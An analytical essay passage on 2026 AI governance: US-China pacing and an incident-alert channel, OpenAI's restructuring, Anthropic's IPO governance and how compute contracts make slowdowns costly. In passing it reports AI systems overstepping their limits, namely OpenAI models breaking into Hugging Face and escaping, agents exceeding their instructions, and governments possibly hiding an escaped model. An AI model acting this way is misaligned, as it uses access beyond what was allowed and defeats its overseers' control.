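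Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that "get ahead first" can become a permanent excuse for putting off pacing, because no measured lead removes the fear that China has a hidden advantage. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States would be more comfortable with pacing once it was further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which isn't a specific target either.

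She examines several of these supposed advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power is of little use without advanced chips. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China is supposed to have more data, but only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese.

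Her argument exposes a flaw in making restraint conditional on a lead that nobody has defined. It doesn't show that any particular slowdown is safe, since an anxious government can still be right about a rival. Congress could define the lead in advance, for example by requiring American developers to slow down whenever an independent measure put China more than six months behind. Opponents would then have to dispute the measure or the number, and could not simply ask for a larger lead.

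### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

A lead over China matters less if China also slows down. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House to set up a channel for AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Amodei welcomed the channel. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

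Under the plan Bessent described on 10 November, the US and China would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Unless both sides agree beforehand on what they must report, a government has a reason to keep quiet about an escaped model, because reporting it would also reveal how capable the model is and how badly it was guarded.

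On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Amodei had asked for limits on this kind of remote access. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its account of the talks, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that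 use AI. If both sides keep to it, the agreement would reduce the danger that a frightened government gives AI control of its weapons, but it doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

An agreement on speed would be much harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because he wants both China's cooperation and the largest possible lead for the democracies. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

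China can make threats too. It controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which weapons makers need, and American data centres depend on Chinese components, according to analysts quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The American threat may weaken over time. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering very few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own.

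## Whether revenue or transformation comes first, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when Amodei announced a six-week training delay, so public investors bore part of the cost. OpenAI had removed the cap on its investors' returns a year earlier. Both companies still describe money as a means to something larger, and observers explain this in four ways.

### Four explanations

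Amodei believes that revenue funds the mission, a view that underlies his race to the top. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic has shown "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing he said the goal was a better industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". If he means it, Anthropic should sometimes accept a real loss for the sake of safety, even when nobody outside the company would notice.

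Sceptics suspect that AI companies use their stated missions to sell shares. The columnist Michael Hiltzik comes close to this view in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, where he counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's 318-page prospectus and warns that good intentions stated in an official document are not binding. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes a critic's claim that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its safety rules do. If the sceptics are right, such a company would show restraint mainly where investors, recruits or customers could see it.

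Others think the aim is power over the outcome. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman feared that Musk wanted this and wondered whether Altman did too. Hegseth accused Anthropic of it in 2026. Founders who wanted power would be more willing to give up income than voting rights.

Private motives may also matter very little, because competition pushes every developer in the same direction. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps asks whether companies will reconsider their guardrails as they face more rivals, including Chinese models that will probably answer anything. The same point appears more formally in the 2013 model, where teams cut precautions without being greedy or careless. If this explanation is right, companies with very different founders should behave alike.

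### How OpenAI changed its form

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once defined AGI by profit. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. The definition mattered because Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's newer technology once AGI was achieved.

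This test might count a very profitable advertising system as AGI but would exclude a system that cured cancer at no profit. But the clause is weak evidence that OpenAI equated AGI with profit. A contract needs a test that both sides can check, and profit is much easier to measure than whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work. The clause also protected Microsoft against the risk that OpenAI would end the deal by declaring that it had achieved AGI.

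On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. Under OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft, a panel of independent experts had to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft kept rights to the models until 2032, even after AGI was reached.

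The restructuring also ended the profit cap, which had left everything above the investors' limit to the nonprofit. Investors wanted this. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of a very large investment conditional on the change. To see what the nonprofit gave up, let V be the total value of OpenAI and K the most that all its investors together could have taken under the cap. The nonprofit used to be entitled to V − K, or nothing if V was below K. Now it owns 0.26V. The old arrangement was better for it whenever

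V > K / 0.74.

OpenAI has not published K. If it were $500 billion, the nonprofit's share would compare as follows:

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit therefore does better without the cap if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse if OpenAI transforms the economy. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which narrows the gap in the last row. The cap existed because OpenAI might transform the economy, and investors gain most from its removal if that happens.

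The nonprofit kept at least formal control. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although at first the two boards had mostly the same members. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors deciding a question of safety or security must consider only the mission, which is stricter than a duty to balance the mission against shareholders' returns. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose directors could damage its owner, Unilever, and were hard to remove. One expert called that "an ill-considered arrangement". OpenAI faced a different risk, because its directors found in 2023 that they could overrule the investors but still lose the support of the staff.

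OpenAI's mission statement changed too. In older tax filings, the nonprofit said its aim was AI that "safely benefits humanity", free from any need to make a financial return. Its filing for 2024 dropped both the word "safely" and the passage about returns, and said it would ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The loss of the passage about returns is more informative, because by then OpenAI did need to make a return. Critics took the removal of "safely" as an admission that safety mattered less, but the new wording is close to that of the 2018 Charter.

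Advertising is a clearer case of money changing OpenAI's plans. In 2024 Altman called advertisements a "last resort", and early in 2026 OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT for users on its free and cheapest paid tiers. Advertising can fund access for people who can't afford a subscription, which suits OpenAI's mission. It also gives OpenAI a reason to keep people talking to ChatGPT for longer, whether or not that benefits them.

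Musk sued in 2024 to stop OpenAI's restructuring, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. OpenAI replied that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, provided he controlled it, and that he had sued too late. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued. The lawsuit had not undone it as of November 2026, when OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation, according to ABC News. A court can rule on what Altman promised Musk in 2015, and on whether Musk complained in time, without determining what OpenAI's goals are now.

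Without the cap, OpenAI could offer the public ordinary shares. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, June 2026) described a race between OpenAI and Anthropic to reach the stock market. Anthropic was the first to file.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells investors that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

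The duty mainly gives directors discretion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations, but they could also have accepted the offer. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a company of Anthropic's size they need at least $2 million in shares. Someone harmed by Claude can't sue to enforce the duty. Directors will normally have met it if they make an informed decision in which they have no personal stake, whichever interest they favor.

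Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's legal form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The trust is meant to provide that accountability. It has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it holds a single share that carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect a majority of the board.

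That majority is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust chooses three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, among whom the founders have the most votes, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

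The founders could gain from leaving the seventh board seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties on the board before the listing. If that rule still applies, Amodei would decide any three-to-three vote.

The seven founders' power over other matters comes from another special share, held by a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many ordinary shares the founders sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who stays has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can outvote all the public investors combined. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of remaining founders drops below three.

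Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares for this kind of limited vote. Stockholders can therefore overrule trustees who were chosen because they own no stock. In a crisis, Anthropic's employees might side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

There may be other ways, not visible to outsiders, to overrule the trust. Loops found nothing in the pre-listing certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also calls the trust opaque but reports that it can stop some of the company's decisions.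 The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

The founders' 50.1% has an innocent explanation, since it stops shareholders from forcing them to put profit first. That explanation fits their hold over the seventh director less well, because the trustees aren't shareholders seeking profit. The founders may have wanted protection from a repeat of OpenAI's crisis, and they may also want the final say over a technology they expect to be decisive. If Anthropic puts revenue ahead of safety, its founders can't blame shareholders, because shareholders have no power to replace them.

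### What Anthropic warns its investors about

In nearly 100 pages of risk factors, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that the company may fail to achieve its purpose. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it also warns that pursuing that purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when doing so hurts shareholders in the near term.

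These warnings are poor evidence of sincerity, because any company selling shares lists every danger it can think of so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) found the document one of the wildest of its kind. Mowshowitz, who expects much worse from AI, thought it played down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The warning about abandoned opportunities doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, but it is more useful, because shareholders who sue over a delayed model will have to explain why they ignored it.

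The business plan is more revealing than the warnings. Mowshowitz reads its core as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Anthropic added in an amended filing of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Four weeks later, Amodei asked for a law that would slow this process. The two positions are consistent if he believes Anthropic must race until everyone has to stop. But investors have bought shares in a company whose plan relies on the recursive self-improvement he wants to delay.

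Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace its development alone. But on the day of the listing, Amodei promised in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic took only a small step with the six-week delay, but it did so alone, so for now Amodei's promise describes the company better than Mowshowitz's conclusion does.

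### Choices that cost something

Cases in which a company had to choose between revenue and its mission are better evidence of its motives than its promises or corporate structure, which can't settle the question. A sacrifice is good evidence of a mission if it was large, outsiders could confirm it, and the company had no selfish reason to make it.

| Choice | What the company gave up | Who could check | Other reasons for the same choice |
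|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | An agreement worth up to $200 million, with much more business at risk | A federal court, with emails and sworn statements | Reputation among recruits and private customers |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Sales to the general public | Anyone could see the limits on access, but few could test the danger | Liability for break-ins, and too few chips |
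| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A launch, and about two months in the competition | Outsiders saw no launch, but only OpenAI had all the test results | Customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks, less whatever small-scale research recovers | Nobody outside has confirmed the original date | Reputation, better security, and chips freed for customers |
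| Anthropic's founders pledge 80% of their wealth | Little so far | Later share sales and gifts will show | Reputation |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence of a motive other than revenue. Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused, both sides' messages ended up in court, and neither liability nor a shortage of chips explains why it objected to only two uses. But the contract was worth up to $200 million, about 4% of Anthropic's revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the serious risk was losing other customers.

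The episode also gives some support to the view that competition makes motives irrelevant, because the Pentagon got another supplier within hours. Anthropic's refusal decided whose model the military would use but had much less effect on what the military could do with AI. The companies' motives or judgements still affected their own actions, since Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same customer in the same week and made different decisions.

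Scarce computing power is the most neglected explanation for restraint. A very large model needs many chips for every answer, so a company that is short of chips may earn more by selling a smaller model to everyone. Anthropic was so short that it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. It may have withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, as it said, but it may also have been glad not to serve it to millions of people. Postponing the training run could even have raised revenue for a few weeks if Anthropic used the freed chips for customers, though reports don't show whether it did.

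Reputation explains most of OpenAI's restraint fairly well. After its models broke into Hugging Face, another escape could have driven away customers and brought in regulators. Its training pauses slowed research, which the public can't see, so they are somewhat better evidence of concern for safety than a postponed launch. Concern for safety and fear of the consequences are hard to separate in a company that has just had an accident, and both lead to the same precautions.

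Each founder held between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, counting some options, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Giving away the pledged 80% would leave each with about $4 billion. Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and a program to match donations added $2 billion to its costs in the third quarter. These commitments are hard to explain by greed alone, but a founder who plans to give away $16 billion has almost as much reason to want a high share price as one who plans to keep it, and may perhaps feel more justified in pursuing it. The pledges indicate what the founders may do with the money, but not how much risk they would take to earn it.

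Other choices went the opposite way. OpenAI ended its profit cap and began to carry advertisements. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, and that employees had told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses tied to the mast. Anthropic gave reasons that don't involve money. Still, the company kept the promise while breaking it would have gained it little, and dropped it when rivals were close and the stakes were enormous. Kreps told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and Anthropic changed the terms of this promise before facing that test.

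### Developers with other sources of money

Google's history suggests that independence from investors doesn't by itself protect a company's mission. Its advertising profits have been enough to fund AI without selling a single model. When it went public in 2004, it told investors its motto was "Don't be evil", but Hiltzik recalls that by 2011 the Federal Trade Commission had accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. Founder control didn't prevent this. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) credits such control at Google's parent company with long bets that paid off, but adds that elsewhere it has often entrenched failure. In AI, Google was cautious until ChatGPT threatened its search business, and then it hurried to protect the profits that had freed it from investors.

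Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share structure to this arrangement in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For years Meta let people download its best models. Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing them cost Meta little and weakened companies that made their money that way.

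Musk warned for a decade about who would control AI, and xAI, the company he founded in 2023, now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX has agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion by 2029. A developer that thought winning the AI race would decide the century would be unlikely to help a rival win it. SpaceX may have had more chips than it could use, or it may expect Anthropic to be ahead whatever it does. In either case, it is behaving like a company that wants revenue. Google similarly supplies Anthropic and owns shares in it while competing with it.

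DeepSeek is the hardest company to fit into any of the four explanations. It grew out of its founder's hedge fund, so it had money without outside investors, and it gives its models away. This is consistent with Liang's statement that he wants AGI more than profit. Giving models away would also make sense for a company that has too few chips to serve the world's users and gains recruits and prestige from publishing. It is hard to reconcile with a wish to control the technology, since DeepSeek can't take back a published model.

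### How computing contracts bind sincere founders

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November. They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the sale price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares promised to employees and others (The Tech Portal, 2026, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*).

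Anthropic's accounts are much better than they first look. Unaudited figures for the first nine months of 2026 show revenue of $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $104 billion. About $94.3 billion of that loss involved no spending. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The loss from running the business was about $1.3 billion, including $567 million in the third quarter, which Anthropic blamed mainly on short-term computing and the donation scheme.

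The larger pressure comes from spending that Anthropic has promised but not yet made. By 10 November its purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, they would bring in $67.8 billion over a year, which would not cover that year's commitments even before Anthropic paid its staff. Anthropic will owe SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month once all of SpaceX's capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December.

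Fixed costs like these make a slowdown more expensive. Suppose two developers each have annual revenue of 100 and costs of 90. Each delays a model and loses 30% of its revenue to a rival. The first pays for computing only as customers use it, so its costs also fall by 30%, to 63, and it still makes a profit of 7. The second has fixed contracts for 80 of its 90 in costs. Only the remaining 10 can shrink, so its costs fall to 87 and it loses 17. With 34 in the bank, it could cover that loss for two years.

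Even if the founders of the second developer cared only about safety, they would still have to worry about revenue, because a bankrupt company can't do safety research or influence its rivals, and its chips, staff and perhaps its models would go to someone else. A founder who puts transformation first would therefore make many of the same decisions as one who puts revenue first. Hiltzik points out that several of Anthropic's contracts can't be cancelled, while many of its customers can leave at any time. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue.

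Anthropic is not in that position yet. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a private placement brought in roughly another $105 billion. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's level. Anthropic could easily afford a delay of six weeks, or even several months. It would run into trouble if a long pause coincided with falling sales, or if it signed many more contracts on the assumption that its growth would continue. Mowshowitz expects it to need more computing than it has ordered.

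A company with too many chips can rent them out, as SpaceX does. That works when one developer slows down and the others badly need capacity. It works much less well if all of them slow down together, as Amodei wants, because there may be few companies left to rent the chips. In a common pause, no company would lose customers to its rivals, but all of them would still have to pay for chips they didn't need. They could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve existing models. But developers with large fixed contracts have a reason to prefer a mild limit on the pace of development to a real pause, even if they sincerely support both.

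Founders do choose how tightly their contracts bind them. Anthropic pays "significantly more" for short-term computing than for similar capacity under multi-year contracts, in effect paying extra to be able to stop. A developer that wanted to keep that freedom could buy more of its computing on short terms, or ask suppliers for the right to suspend payments if a regulator or its own board ordered a pause. Suppliers would charge for such a clause, and the amount a company was willing to pay would be better evidence of its priorities than another statement of purpose.
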